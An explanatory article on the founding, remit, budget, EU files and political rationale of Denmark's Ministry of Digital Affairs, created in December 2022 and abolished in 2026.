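# Denmark's Ministry of Digital Affairs: founding in December 2022, mandate and abolition in 2026

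## How was digital policy run in Denmark before December 2022?

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (Digitaliseringsministeriet) was Denmark's ministry for digital policy. It began on 15 December 2022 as a joint ministry for digital government and gender equality, and from 29 August 2024 it covered only digital matters. On 3 June 2026 Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen's new government abolished it and moved its work to the ministry for research and education, under a resolution from the Prime Minister's Office (Statsministeriet, 2026).

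In the decade before the Ministry of Digital Affairs was founded, several ministers shared responsibility for digital policy. The Ministry of Finance ran most of the state's common digital systems. The Ministry of Industry, Business and Financial Affairs (Erhvervsministeriet, here the Business ministry) dealt with technology companies and the EU rules for them. Other ministries were responsible for telecoms and much of cyber security.

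### Royal resolutions and remits

A Danish prime minister can create a ministry in a day under section 14 of the constitution. In the English translation, *Denmark Constitution*, the King appoints and dismisses the ministers, decides how many there will be and distributes "the duties of government among them". The monarch does not use this power personally, because the royal signature is valid only beside a minister's, and the minister who signs is responsible. Elm-Larsen (2025), in *Replik*, therefore treats the distribution of work as the prime minister's prerogative.

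In practice, the prime minister submits a list of proposed decisions to the monarch. Once the monarch approves it, the list becomes a royal resolution, the formal decision that creates, renames or abolishes ministries and divides work among them without an act of parliament.

A resolution moves a remit (*ressort*), the set of subjects for which a minister is legally and politically responsible. Most ministers have a department, which is their own secretariat, and one or more agencies, which are separate bodies that carry out policy under the ministry. A resolution may therefore move a whole agency to another ministry, split a department in two, or leave every official in place and change only the minister who is responsible for their work.

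*Hvad sker der, når regeringen gennemfører en ressortændring?* (Hansen and Hammer, 2025) describes what happens inside the administration when responsibilities move between ministries. Hansen and Hammer work at Økonomistyrelsen, the agency for the state's financial administration. Legally, a change takes effect as soon as the government announces it, and ministers can start on their new subjects immediately. The practical changes take longer because a new ministry needs its own network, filing system, accounts and payroll. Until those exist, the ministries that gave up the work often keep supporting it. Moving a whole agency is comparatively simple because its staff and routines move with it.

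Funding complicates reorganisations because the annual Finance Act still follows the old division of ministries. Elm-Larsen sees a paradox in this, since the prime minister's prerogative can alter a structure of responsibility that parliament has laid down in law, and for a time the public cannot tell which minister answers for which appropriation. Danish governments have often reorganised ministries despite this problem. Hansen and Hammer list seven large reorganisations between 2011 and 2024, with smaller changes every year.

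### The Agency for Digital Government

The Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), which the government set up in 2011 under the Ministry of Finance, was the central body for public digitalisation. Its task, according to its *Organisation and responsibilities*, is to carry out the government's policies for the digital public sector and to run large parts of the country's digital service infrastructure. It had about 200 employees in early 2017 and about 350 by the time of its annual report for 2022, *Årsrapport* (2023).

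Most Danes knew the agency through its systems, such as MitID, the national electronic identity used to log in to public services and banks. The state and the banks own MitID in partnership. It came into use in October 2021 to replace an older login, NemID. By the end of 2022, about 4.9 million NemID users had created a MitID, and MitID accounted for more than 95 per cent of logins to public and private self-service.

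Digital Post, which public authorities use to send letters to citizens and companies, had been compulsory for companies since 2013 and for citizens since 2014. The agency launched a new version on 21 March 2022. It was also responsible for the citizen portal borger.dk, the public-sector login service NemLog-in, and NemKonto, the register of bank accounts that authorities pay money into.

Running these systems took up most of the budget. The agency spent roughly 797 million kroner on its operations in 2022, of which about 599 million, or three-quarters, went to digital infrastructure. Law and digitalisation, the heading closest to regulation, received 12 million. The year was unusual because the agency was introducing MitID, the new Digital Post and a new NemLog-in while still paying for NemID. Even so, judging by its accounts, the agency mainly operated public systems and had a small legal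 staff.

The changeover to MitID was partly delayed and missed some targets. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen aimed for 70 per cent of users to be satisfied with MitID, but measured 64 per cent. The business version, MitID Erhverv, launched later than planned, in October 2022. It had about 90,000 organisations by the end of the year, against a target of around 170,000.

The agency also coordinated policy across levels of government. Since 2001 the state, municipalities and regions had agreed a series of joint strategies for public digitalisation, and in June 2022 they concluded the sixth, for 2022–25. A minister could set a direction, but municipalities and regions deliver much of the welfare state, so much of the work depended on agreements with Local Government Denmark (KL) and Danish Regions, the associations that negotiate for them.

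### Digitalisation as a finance matter

The agency was part of the Ministry of Finance, so its digitalisation work served the ministry's mission of sound economic policy, growth, productivity and a more efficient public sector. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Årsrapport* (2017) described the agency's central contribution to that mission as ensuring that digitalisation produced efficiency gains, along with good and flexible digital service. Digital letters were cheaper than paper ones, and a common login saved each authority the cost of building its own.

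The agency measured its work by more than efficiency. Its infrastructure targets for 2022 concerned take-up and user satisfaction, not savings. Its work had also spread into subjects with no obvious link to the budget. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Årsrapport* (2020) describes its part in setting up a national Data Ethics Council in 2019 and in the artificial intelligence strategy that the government launched in March 2019 for the public and private sectors. Between 2020 and 2022, a fund under the agency supported 40 trials of new technology in municipalities and regions, including a project to help eye doctors judge more quickly which patients needed treatment.

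By 2022 the Ministry of Finance was writing digital policy for the whole country. A partnership of business, labour-market organisations, researchers, municipalities and regions had given the government 46 recommendations in autumn 2021. The government responded in May 2022 with Finansministeriet's *Danmarks digitaliseringsstrategi* (2022), a plan of 61 initiatives and more than 2 billion kroner over five years. The strategy covered both public administration and business, for which earlier governments had kept separate strategies. It dealt with cyber security, small companies, health care, the green transition and digital skills, and provided for a new Digitalisation Council to advise the government, with the agency as its secretariat. It left the existing division of responsibilities for digital policy unchanged.

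### The innovation minister of 2016

Denmark had given digitalisation its own minister once before. On 28 November 2016 Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen, of the liberal party Venstre, brought two more parties into his government and made Sophie Løhde, until then health minister, minister for public innovation. Some of the press took this for a new ministry. Basu reported in *Denmark creates a ministry for public sector innovation* that it would take over the digital agency and several other bodies from the Ministry of Finance.

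Løhde had no ministry of her own. The only ministry created by the resolution from Statsministeriet (2016) was the Ministry for Economic Affairs and the Interior, which went to another minister. The resolution assigned Løhde a group of subjects "belonging under the finance minister", with the departmental work on them to be done in the Ministry of Finance under her leadership and responsibility. Hansen and Hammer also count one new ministry in the 2016 reorganisation.

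Løhde's portfolio covered digitalisation and IT, public-sector modernisation and management, collective bargaining, pay and pensions. She was responsible for four agencies, including the Agency for Digital Government. The government asked Folketinget, the parliament, for 6.2 million kroner in 2017 for a minister's secretariat, to be placed in the Finance Ministry's department. Løhde had full responsibility for the Agency for Digital Government but no department of her own, and the agency remained part of the Ministry of Finance.

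The arrangement lasted two and a half years. In March 2019, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Årsrapport* (2019) still placed the agency under "the Ministry of Finance and the innovation minister". Mette Frederiksen formed a Social Democratic minority government that June, and the royal resolution of 27 June 2019 abolished four ministerial posts. Finansministeriet's *Aktstykke nr. 13* (2019), an application to parliament for funds, places one of them in the Ministry of Finance. It does not name the post, but Løhde's was the only ministerial post there besides the finance minister's. The agency's next annual report, from March 2020, mentions only the Ministry of Finance.

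When responsibility for the agency passed back to the finance minister in 2019, its staff stayed in the same ministry. The episode is therefore a precedent for appointing a digital minister without creating a digital ministry.

### Who held what in autumn 2022

Just before December 2022, the finance minister was responsible for public-sector digitalisation, which covered the agency, the common systems, the joint strategies with municipalities and regions, and the use of artificial intelligence in public services.

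Rules for private companies were the Business ministry's affair, and three EU regulations made up much of that work:

- The AI Act sets harmonised rules for artificial intelligence according to risk, with the strictest duties on the uses most likely to do harm. In autumn 2022 it was still a proposal, and the Business ministry handled the Danish side of the negotiations.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA) lays down the duties of online platforms and other intermediaries, for instance in dealing with illegal content.
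- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules of fair competition for the largest digital platforms.

The DSA and the DMA both entered into force in November 2022, though most of their obligations applied only later.

Two ministers were therefore responsible for artificial intelligence. A hospital region that wanted to test an algorithm could apply to a fund under the Ministry of Finance, while the Business ministry handled the law that would later decide whether a company could sell the same algorithm. The two ministries did cooperate. In September 2022, for example, the Agency for Digital Government and the Business ministry's agency, Erhvervsstyrelsen, jointly launched a portal for finding public data. That year, a centre for public-sector innovation also moved from the Agency for Digital Government to the Business ministry's area.

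The Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities was responsible for telecoms, and social media policy was also outside the Ministry of Finance. Neither was among the six fields of work that the agency listed for 2022: infrastructure, data and technology, cyber and information security, digital service, law, and IT management. The agency has since added a telecommunications division.

Responsibility for cyber security was also divided. The agency tracked how well state bodies met the international standard for information security and ran a hotline for victims of identity theft. The Centre for Cyber Security belonged to the Ministry of Defence. Most of the centre stayed there until the reorganisation of August 2024, which Statsministeriet's *Bekendtgørelse om ændring i forretningernes fordeling mellem ministrene* (2024) put into legal form.

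Under this division, each subject went to the minister whose other work it most resembled: common IT systems went with public spending, platform rules with competition and trade, and networks with utilities. But no minister was responsible for digital policy as a whole.

### The election and the new government

On 5 October 2022 Frederiksen called a general election for 1 November. She submitted her government's resignation the day after the vote, and her ministers stayed on as caretakers while the parties negotiated, according to WordDisk's *Frederiksen I Cabinet*. The talks lasted six weeks and were the longest in modern Danish history.

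Danish cabinets usually lack a majority and depend on other parties for support in parliament. Frederiksen's second government was a majority coalition of her Social Democrats, their main rival Venstre, and the Moderates, a new centre party under Løkke Rasmussen. It was Denmark's first majority government since 1993–94 and its first coalition across the two traditional blocs since the late 1970s, according to *Denmark has received a new Government* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark, 2022).

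Frederiksen presented the government to Queen Margrethe on 15 December 2022. It had 23 ministers: eleven Social Democrats, seven from Venstre and five Moderates. Reuters reported in *Danish PM picks right-leaning rivals as key ministers in new government* (2022) that the leaders of the two partner parties took senior posts. Jakob Ellemann-Jensen of Venstre became deputy prime minister and defence minister, and Løkke Rasmussen, who had appointed the innovation minister six years earlier, became foreign minister. Løhde returned as minister for the interior and health. Marie Bjerre of Venstre became minister for digital government and minister for gender equality. A royal resolution of the same day moved the Agency for Digital Government out of the Ministry of Finance for the first time since 2011.

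## What did the new ministry take over in December 2022?

The new ministry for digital government and gender equality (Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet) took over work from the ministries of Finance, Transport, Business, and Interior and Housing. The Business ministry remained responsible for regulating technology companies.

### The four transfers

Statsministeriet's Order no. 15, which Frederiksen signed on 10 January 2023, gives the legal text of the royal resolution. Section 2 lists what each of the four ministries gave up.

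The Ministry of Finance handed over digitalisation and IT, including IT modernisation and the Agency for Digital Government. MitID, Digital Post and the other common systems moved with the agency. The resolution excluded only the government IT council (Statens It-råd), which reviews the state's IT projects. The Ministry of Finance also kept Statens It, which runs computer systems for many state bodies. A ministry letter published by Folketinget shows that both were still under the Ministry of Finance in September 2024.

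The new ministry took over the gender equality department and all its responsibilities from the Ministry of Transport. The department was unrelated to digital policy. It had been under the previous transport minister, Trine Bramsen, because she was also minister for gender equality.

Third, the ministry took over Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. The office had to move to another ministry anyway, because the same resolution abolished the Ministry of the Interior and Housing and divided its work among several others.

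The Business ministry's item is the longest and the least precise. It covers digitalisation in business and tasks related to companies' digital growth, digital security and data protection. It names one scheme, SMV:Digital, which gives grants to small and medium-sized firms. It also covers EU matters "related to data and digitalisation in business". The resolution does not mention artificial intelligence, but the joint ministry took over the AI Act from the Business ministry.

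The reference to data protection concerned only help for companies. The justice minister was responsible for general data protection and data ethics, along with the data protection authority (Datatilsynet) and the Data Ethics Council, according to Folketinget's *Velkommen til Udvalget for Digitalisering og It* (2024), a guide for members of parliament's digital committee.

### Marie Bjerre and Mia Wagner

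Marie Bjerre, a 36-year-old lawyer who had been in parliament since 2019, was the first minister. In an interview with the finance workers' union Finansforbundet, *New minister for digitalisation calls for more focus* (2023), she recalled that her party leader, Jakob Ellemann-Jensen, called late on 14 December to offer her the post. She could not tell from the title alone what the job involved, and she asked so many questions that he wondered whether she needed time to think. She took office the next day. She addressed her handover speech, *Marie Bjerres tale ved ministeroverdragelse* (2022), to Bramsen.

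The ministry moved into the former Interior and Housing building on Stormgade in Copenhagen. Boxes of paper and computer screens were still in the reception hall when the union's interviewer visited for an article published on 6 March 2023.

Bjerre's official diary, Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Åbenhedsordning* (2023), shows that she worked on both digitalisation and gender equality. In March 2023 she spent five days at the UN Commission on the Status of Women in New York, and the following week she spoke at a robotics conference in Odense. On 27 June she launched an action plan against partner violence and met the press about a proposal on digital inclusion. In September she attended two Nordic ministerial meetings in Reykjavik four days apart, one on digitalisation and the other on gender equality.

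Bjerre lost the post for two weeks in autumn 2023. Ellemann-Jensen left politics in October, which led to a reshuffle of Venstre's ministers on 23 November. Birkebaek (2023) reported for Reuters that Mia Wagner, an investor known from the Danish version of *Shark Tank*, would become minister for digitalisation and gender equality. Bjerre returned on 7 December 2023 and held both posts until 29 August 2024, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Denmark's *CV Marie Bjerre*.

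### The 2023 budget

The ministry presented its first budget to parliament on 24 March 2023. The figures below, in million kroner, come from Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Præsentation af § 25 på FFL23* (2023). The 2022 figures show what the same activities received under their previous ministries.

| Budget line | 2022 | 2023 | Previous ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department | 26.2 | 55.6 | All four |
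| Agency for Digital Government | 271.7 | 266.7 | Finance and Business |
| Joint public initiatives | 431.5 | 406.9 | Finance |
| Grants for joint public digitalisation | 30.5 | 32.2 | Finance |
| Investment fund for new technology | 60.5 | 0 | Finance |
| Statistics Denmark | 269.2 | 277.2 | Interior and Housing |
| Gender equality grants | 28.8 | 26.8 | Transport |
| Digital Hub Denmark | 23.1 | 0 | Business |
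| Reserves | 50.7 | 120.6 | Finance and Business |
| Total | 1,192.2 | 1,186.0 | |

The total barely changed, so the new ministry did not bring new money for digital policy. It planned to spend somewhat more than its grant, 1,254.6 million kroner, by drawing 68.6 million from the joint public initiatives account.

The department's budget more than doubled, from 26.2 to 55.6 million kroner, which the ministry attributed mainly to the cost of creating the department. Finansministeriet's *Finanslov for finansåret 2023*, the Finance Act for the year, shows the department's staff growing from 31 to 88 person-years. Funding for gender equality policy within the department stayed at 14.8 million. All the growth was in general work, which rose from 11.5 to 40.8 million.

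The agency's 266.7 million included 15.2 million, or under 6 per cent, transferred from the budget of the Danish Business Authority (Erhvervsstyrelsen) along with the authority's work on business digitalisation. The agency still mainly served the public sector, but the Finance Act widened its task to designing and carrying out digital policy across the public sector "and in relation to business". Its work also included the EU's digital measures.

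An agency outside the new ministry handled some of its practical work. The Danish Business Authority had run the customer centre for MitID, Digital Post and borger.dk since 2019, and a later account published by Folketinget shows that it continued to do so on the joint ministry's behalf.

Joint public initiatives were the largest item, at 406.9 million. This account paid for common infrastructure and for digital projects agreed with the municipalities and regions. The grant fell by 24.6 million from 2022, partly because the ministry expected to finish developing the large infrastructure projects in 2023. The reserves held a further 83 million for the switch to new digital infrastructure.

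Statistics Denmark had a grant of 277.2 million and earned another 210.2 million, much of it by selling data and analysis. It had 551 person-years, six times as many as the department. But the minister had little control over its work because the law gives it extensive professional independence. It came under the minister only in matters of budget and staff, though the minister also appointed seven members of its board.

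The 26.8 million for gender equality went to grants. Together with the 14.8 million inside the department, this made up about 3.5 per cent of the ministry's money. That share excludes 136.1 million the ministry had not yet entered in its budget, which the parties had set aside for 2023–26 for the plan against partner violence and partner killings.

Business support was smaller still. SMV:Digital had 38.3 million to give out, all from the EU, so it cost the ministry nothing net. The grant for Digital Hub Denmark, an association that promoted the country's digital companies, had expired. In May 2023 parliament's Finance Committee approved a request from Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet (2023) for 3.5 million for the hub and 22 million for Danish projects on testing artificial intelligence that had won EU tenders.

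Judged by its budget, the joint ministry mainly ran public IT systems and, to a lesser extent, produced statistics. The agency and the joint public initiatives together received 57 per cent of the grants. However, the budget is a poor measure of the ministry's influence over legislation, because negotiating an EU regulation takes a few officials and costs very little. The accounts have no line for the AI Act, the ministry's most important new responsibility.

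### Four months without a settled remit

Folketinget, the Danish parliament, generally models its committees on the ministers' remits. On 16 December, its Standing Orders Committee decided to create a Committee on Digitalisation and IT. The Socialist People's Party (SF) had separately proposed such a committee to work with other committees on the problems of a digital society. Folketinget (2022) set out the change in a report of 20 December, and it took effect on 23 December.

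The committee had a wider remit than the ministry. Its subjects included IT and digitalisation in the public and private sectors, data ethics, and citizens' rights in the digital world, and it could discuss the digital aspects of other committees' business. Bjerre also answered to the existing committee on gender equality.

Bjerre briefed the digital committee on 18 January 2023. Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 2* (2023) records that the committee's chair, Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen of SF, asked for the main points of the briefing in writing. The committee also asked for an organisation chart, the main laws in the minister's area, and a list of EU proposals with the minister responsible for each.

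In Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Svar på henvendelse af 18. januar 2023* (2023), dated 2 February, Bjerre explained that the ministry was still clarifying its remit with the Business ministry and the Ministry of Finance. It therefore could not draw an organisation chart or say which EU matters it held. She enclosed a list of laws, but it covered only the agency's existing area and might still change.

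Bjerre had been legally responsible for the transferred subjects since December. But it was unclear which proposals, laws and officials the phrase about EU matters and business digitalisation covered, so the ministries had to negotiate the details afterwards.

Members of parliament were also unsure of the boundary. On 22 February 2023, Bech-Nielsen asked Bjerre what had become of two bodies that the previous government had set up (Folketinget, *Spørgsmål 14*, 2023). These were the Digitalisation Council, which had come from the Ministry of Finance's strategy, and an expert group on technology giants, which the Business ministry had announced in June 2022 and whose secretariat was still in that ministry.

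The March budget presentation already included the 15.2 million from the Danish Business Authority, so the ministries had agreed on at least part of the division by then. Bjerre announced the final settlement on 24 April, just over four months after the ministry was created, in Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Opfølgende svar på henvendelse af 18. januar 2023* (2023). She attached the organisation chart, a full list of laws and a table of EU proposals.

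### Seven EU files

Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Tabeloversigt over aktuelle EU-retsakter under DLM* lists seven proposals under negotiation that the joint ministry had taken over, along with the ministry previously responsible for each.

| Proposal | Subject | Previously held by | Stage in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Harmonised rules for artificial intelligence | Business | Final negotiations expected in spring |
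| AI liability directive | Liability rules for artificial intelligence | Business | Proposed in September 2022 |
| Data Act | Access to and use of data | Business | Council position expected at the end of March |
| ePrivacy regulation | Privacy in electronic communications | Business | Final negotiations |
| eIDAS 2.0 | A European digital identity | Finance | Final negotiations |
| Interoperable Europe Act | Public IT systems that work together across borders | Finance | Under negotiation in the Council |
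| Cyber Resilience Act | Security requirements for digital products | Business and Defence | Under negotiation in the Council |

Both proposals on artificial intelligence, including the AI Act, came from the Business ministry, although the agency that moved from the Ministry of Finance had already worked on artificial intelligence. The two proposals from the Ministry of Finance, on digital identity and public IT systems, were close to the agency's daily work.

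Until the transfer, responsibility for artificial intelligence was split between two ministers. From 2023, Bjerre was responsible both for its use in public administration and for Denmark's part in negotiating the law that would regulate it.

A minister who holds an EU file decides, within limits set by parliament, what Denmark tries to achieve in the negotiations. When the European Commission proposes a law, the government must send parliament a memorandum on it within four weeks of the Danish version appearing. Under the procedures for EU business compiled in Folketinget's *Europaudvalgets konsoliderede beretninger*, the minister keeps the European Affairs Committee informed and, for far-reaching proposals, presents a negotiating mandate to it before Denmark fixes its position.

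The committee's chair works out whether a majority opposes the mandate without holding a vote, by counting each party's members as representing all of that party's seats in parliament. If no majority opposes it, the government negotiates on the basis of the mandate. The government may have to come back with a revised mandate if the proposal changes fundamentally or a very different compromise emerges.

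The foreign minister explained in Udenrigsministeriet's *EUU alm. del* (2020) that the responsible minister writes the mandate, pursues it in the negotiations and judges whether Denmark should ultimately vote for or against. A mandate can give a point one of three grades of emphasis. If the government attaches "weight" or "great weight" to a point, it will work for it politically. If it attaches "decisive weight" and does not get its way, it automatically votes against the law.

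When Bjerre took over the AI Act, the member states had already agreed their common position. The next stage was a trilogue, the final negotiation between the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission. She could still influence the compromise and Denmark's final vote, but Denmark had set its mandate for the Council's position while the Business ministry was responsible for the Act.

In a typical sequence from her diary, Bjerre met the European Affairs Committee on 26 May 2023 and attended the EU's council of telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg a week later. Most of the seven proposals went through that council, although telecoms in Denmark were outside her remit.

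In a speech to the digital committee that spring, published by Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet, Bjerre said the government's first priority on artificial intelligence was to complete the AI Act. She had no plans for a Danish law before the EU negotiations ended. The ministry was already considering how to apply the regulation, for instance through test facilities, guidance and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision.

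### What the Business ministry kept

The table covers only proposals under negotiation, so it omits the DSA and the DMA, which had already become law, and can't show which ministry held them. The September 2024 letter published by Folketinget shows that the Business ministry gave up the regulation of technology companies, supervision under the DSA, its Center for Tech and the secretariat of the expert group on technology giants only in that year's reorganisation, so none of these moved in December 2022. The DMA stayed with the Business ministry even in 2024.

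The 2023 Finance Act also funded work on social media under the Business ministry. Finansministeriet set aside 4.1 million kroner a year until 2025 for this work at the Competition and Consumer Authority, one of that ministry's agencies. The money came from a digitalisation reserve that had moved to the joint ministry. Bjerre met Apple in May 2023, but the officials who dealt with technology companies' duties as platforms worked for another minister.

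## Why did the government create a separate ministry?

Frederiksen's government gave almost no reasons for the ministry when creating it. Bjerre offered a few sentences of explanation on the day she took office and a fuller one in March 2023. Other explanations, such as a wish to bring scattered work together or to find enough posts for three parties, are inferred from how the government set up the ministry.

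### The coalition programme and the first speeches

The three parties' coalition programme, Regeringen's *Ansvar for Danmark* (2022), has a section on gender equality but none on digitalisation. Its main passage on digital policy is one item in the section on growth and does not mention plans for a ministry. The parties promised there to keep Denmark a digital front-runner and to continue investing in digitalisation and automation in the public and private sectors. They also wanted everyone to be able to take part, whatever their digital skills.

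The programme has digital promises in other sections too. Under the heading of dignity, the parties wanted simpler rules for exempting older and socially vulnerable people from digital self-service. They also planned a white paper on protecting children online, which might lead to a new law. In the section on the media, they promised stronger democratic control of the technology giants and stricter liability for social media.

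The programme's section on how the coalition would govern has no plan for a digital ministry, which Frederiksen created a day after the programme came out. The section does include a plan for an expert group to study the Ministry of Justice's remit and how a ministry of national security could be set up. The division of work would be based on an analysis of the advantages and drawbacks, including cost and implementation.

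The party leaders presented the programme to the press on 14 December 2022. *Mette Frederiksens tale ved pressemøde om regeringsdannelsen* (2022) deals mainly with employment, vocational education, climate, defence and tax. *Jakob Ellemann-Jensens tale ved pressemøde om regeringsdannelsen* (2022) lists what Venstre had won in the negotiations, chiefly tax cuts and more free choice in public services. *Lars Løkke Rasmussens tale ved pressemøde om regeringsdannelsen* (2022) focuses on compromise across the old blocs and on health care. None of the leaders mentioned digitalisation or a new ministry, although Ellemann-Jensen telephoned Bjerre that night to offer her the post. This is weak evidence of how much they cared, because the press conference was about policy and Frederiksen did not present her ministers until the next day.

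In her handover speech on 15 December, which was mostly about gender equality, Bjerre said the government was raising its ambitions with an entirely new ministry because the future held both challenges and opportunities. She mentioned growth, prosperity, climate solutions and better health, and said she wanted digital services to be easy for everyone to use, regardless of age or digital skill. She didn't explain why this required taking the work away from the Ministry of Finance. She called herself Denmark's first digitalisation minister, though Løhde, as innovation minister, had been responsible for much of the same work.

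A month later, the prime minister still had not added to this. In her statement to the new parliament on 17 January, *Redegørelse af statsministeren i henhold til forretningsordenens § 19, stk. 2*, Frederiksen (2023) went through the government's main reforms. She mentioned digitalisation once, in a list of fields where Danish companies lead the world, and did not mention the ministry.

### Bjerre's account in March 2023

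In an interview with the union Finansforbundet, Bjerre said, "The pressure for establishing a separate ministry has been intense." She said the government wanted to give digitalisation its own focus and keep up momentum. In her view, digitalisation had been treated in the Ministry of Finance as a technical matter and a way of making the state more efficient, but had since become a policy area in its own right.

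She gave examples of questions that an efficiency programme would not settle. One was employee monitoring, where some employers had recorded details such as how long a person spent reading an email. Others were data ethics and people's ability to navigate a digital society. She regarded these as political responsibilities and wanted to take part in the public debate about them. She also expected more EU regulation, on which Denmark would need a strong voice.

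Bjerre also thought the state should own the critical digital systems and let private companies build services on them, as in the energy sector, where the state owns the supply lines and companies put up wind turbines.

In the longer term, she expected a digitalisation minister to become as indispensable as a climate minister. Individual ministries had once dealt with sustainability separately, she said, but since Denmark got its first climate minister 16 years earlier, a government without one had become unthinkable. She also pointed out that other European countries already had digitalisation ministers. *New government*, an article in Aarhus University's newspaper Omnibus, reported that digital affairs stayed in a minister's title in 2026, but as part of the research minister's.

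This account is the best evidence of the government's reasoning, but it came from the minister almost three months after the decision. She had not known what the post involved when Ellemann-Jensen offered it to her, so she may have been describing her later view of the job as much as the party leaders' reasons for creating it. Her reasons also included data ethics and general data protection, which were the justice minister's responsibility.

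In April, Bjerre made another argument in her preface to a report from Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet (2023). She wrote that Denmark seemed to have lost speed and was no longer first in Europe for digitalisation, though it still led other rankings. Other countries were moving faster, she argued, and Denmark needed new momentum. This supports giving digital policy more attention, but the report appeared four months after the ministry was founded, so it could not have prompted the decision to create it.

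### Earlier calls for a digital minister

At least some of the pressure Bjerre described came from interest groups. The union Finansforbundet wrote that it had called for a digitalisation minister for several years, along with other, unnamed unions, business organisations and companies. Finansforbundet had its own interest in the subject because its members work in a heavily digitalised industry, and it used the interview to raise the issue of collecting data about employees.

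The Digitisation Partnership, which gave the previous government some of its most influential advice, did not ask for a minister. The partnership, which worked from March to October 2021, had 28 members, according to the Agency for Digital Government's *The Danish Government Digitisation Partnership*. None of the titles of its 46 recommendations mentions a minister or a ministry.

The Danish Government Digitisation Partnership's *Visions and recommendations for Denmark as a digital pioneer* called for "a strong coordinating authority" responsible for digital development as a whole. The authority would choose the essential technology that public bodies share and oversee the introduction of digital solutions across the country, while local bodies would keep ownership of their own projects. A new ministry could fill that role, but so could a more powerful agency within the Ministry of Finance.

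The partnership's advice on Europe was close to what Bjerre said later. Its members argued that EU rules increasingly determined how Denmark could digitalise, and that the government should work with business to influence them early, citing the proposed rules on artificial intelligence and data sharing. They also recommended stronger EU action to stop social media from undermining democracy, and more money for the Danish data protection authority.

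The idea that digitalisation was more than a technical subject also predated Bjerre's appointment. Tigerrådet, a council launched in March 2021, had the task of moving the discussion from technology to how the future could become a better place to live. Its *Fra Museskridt til Tigerspring* (2022) set out a vision for Denmark in 2042.

### The Digitalisation Council

The partnership's other organisational proposal was a permanent council. The previous government set one up in September 2022, three months before the ministry was founded. Under Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Kommissorium for Digitaliseringsrådet*, the council advises the government, evaluates digital initiatives and contributes to a new strategy for 2026–27. It has a chair and ten members and was expected to meet four or five times a year. It must finish its work by the end of 2027.

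Bjerre first met the council on 16 January 2023. Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Referat fra 1. møde i Digitaliseringsrådet 16. januar 2023* (2023) lists the following members, all of whom attended except Andreas Cleve.

| Member | Position |
|---|---|
| Nana Bule (chair) | Former chief executive, Microsoft Denmark |
| André Rogaczewski | Founder and chief executive, Netcompany, an IT company |
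| Andreas Cleve | Founder and chief executive, Corti |
| Tommy Ahlers | Entrepreneur and former research minister for Venstre |
| Rikke Hougaard Zeberg | Director, DI-Digital, an industry association |
| Brian Mikkelsen | Chief executive, Dansk Erhverv, a business organisation |
| Anja C. Jensen | President, HK Danmark, a trade union |
| Claus Jensen | President, Dansk Metal, a trade union |
| Pernille Blach Hansen | Regional director, Central Denmark Region |
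| Pernille Halberg Salamon | Chief executive, Hørsholm Municipality |
| Mikkel Flyverbom | Professor, Copenhagen Business School |

The minister presented four priorities: the green transition, digital growth in companies, relieving the labour shortage, and inclusion and responsibility. In the first three, digitalisation is largely a means to other goals, much as it had been for the Ministry of Finance. Only the last is close to the ethical questions she stressed in March.

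The council's discussion began with the previous government's digitalisation strategy of May 2022. Members asked for simpler rules on new technology, better digital skills from primary school to adult education, and a strategic direction for emerging fields such as quantum technology. They also wanted a strong, responsible and coordinating role in cyber security, which the new ministry had not provided because much of the responsibility was still with the Ministry of Defence.

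Business organisations and unions now had regular access to a minister whose title included digitalisation, which was part of what Finansforbundet and others had wanted. The minutes do not include an assessment of the ministry itself.

### Political weight, scattered work and ministerial posts

Bjerre's explanation was that digital questions needed more political weight, and the new structure gave them some. Her predecessor in the field was finance minister and had to handle digitalisation alongside the entire state budget, whereas Bjerre could give speeches on it, answer to a dedicated parliamentary committee and represent Denmark in EU negotiations. But her attention was divided too, because she was also responsible for gender equality, which had its own legislation, international meetings and political conflicts. The pairing fits poorly with her aim of giving digitalisation a separate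 focus. At first she even used the same slogan for both, calling herself the minister of opportunities when she spoke about equality in the handover speech and applying the phrase to digitalisation in March.

The ministry's early plans do not show a clear rise in priority either. Its first budget was no larger than the budgets of the activities it took over. In a parliamentary answer of 17 March 2023, Bjerre said the government had not decided what to do with the parts of the 2022 strategy that parliament's parties had not yet agreed on. The government's own digitalisation strategy of November 2023 had 25 initiatives and about 800 million kroner over four years. The 2022 plan was larger, but the two are not directly comparable because work on parts of the earlier plan was already under way. The new strategy gave priority to artificial intelligence, digital skills and the green transition,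 and included technology as an elective subject in primary and lower secondary school. Like the 2022 plan, it went beyond making administration efficient.

A wish to gather scattered digital work would explain the transfers from the ministries of Finance and Business better than a wish for political weight alone. It would also fit the partnership's call for coordination. The transfers put both proposed EU laws on artificial intelligence under the minister who dealt with its use in public services. Yet the government left telecoms, general data protection and the regulation of technology companies with other ministers. It also split the advisory bodies. Bjerre confirmed in an answer to parliament that the Digitalisation Council had moved to her ministry, while the expert group on technology giants stayed with the business minister, according to Folketinget. Gathering digital work may have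 been one aim, but the government had clearly not worked out a complete plan for it. Bjerre needed until late April to settle her remit with the ministries that had given up the work. By contrast, the coalition programme called for an analysis before any new security ministry was created.

The coalition may have created the ministry in haste because it needed posts. Three parties had to divide 23 ministers among them after six weeks of negotiations, and a new post could help them agree. This would explain why the ministry was unannounced, had an unfamiliar title and covered two unrelated subjects. It is an inference, since none of the leaders gave this reason in their speeches.

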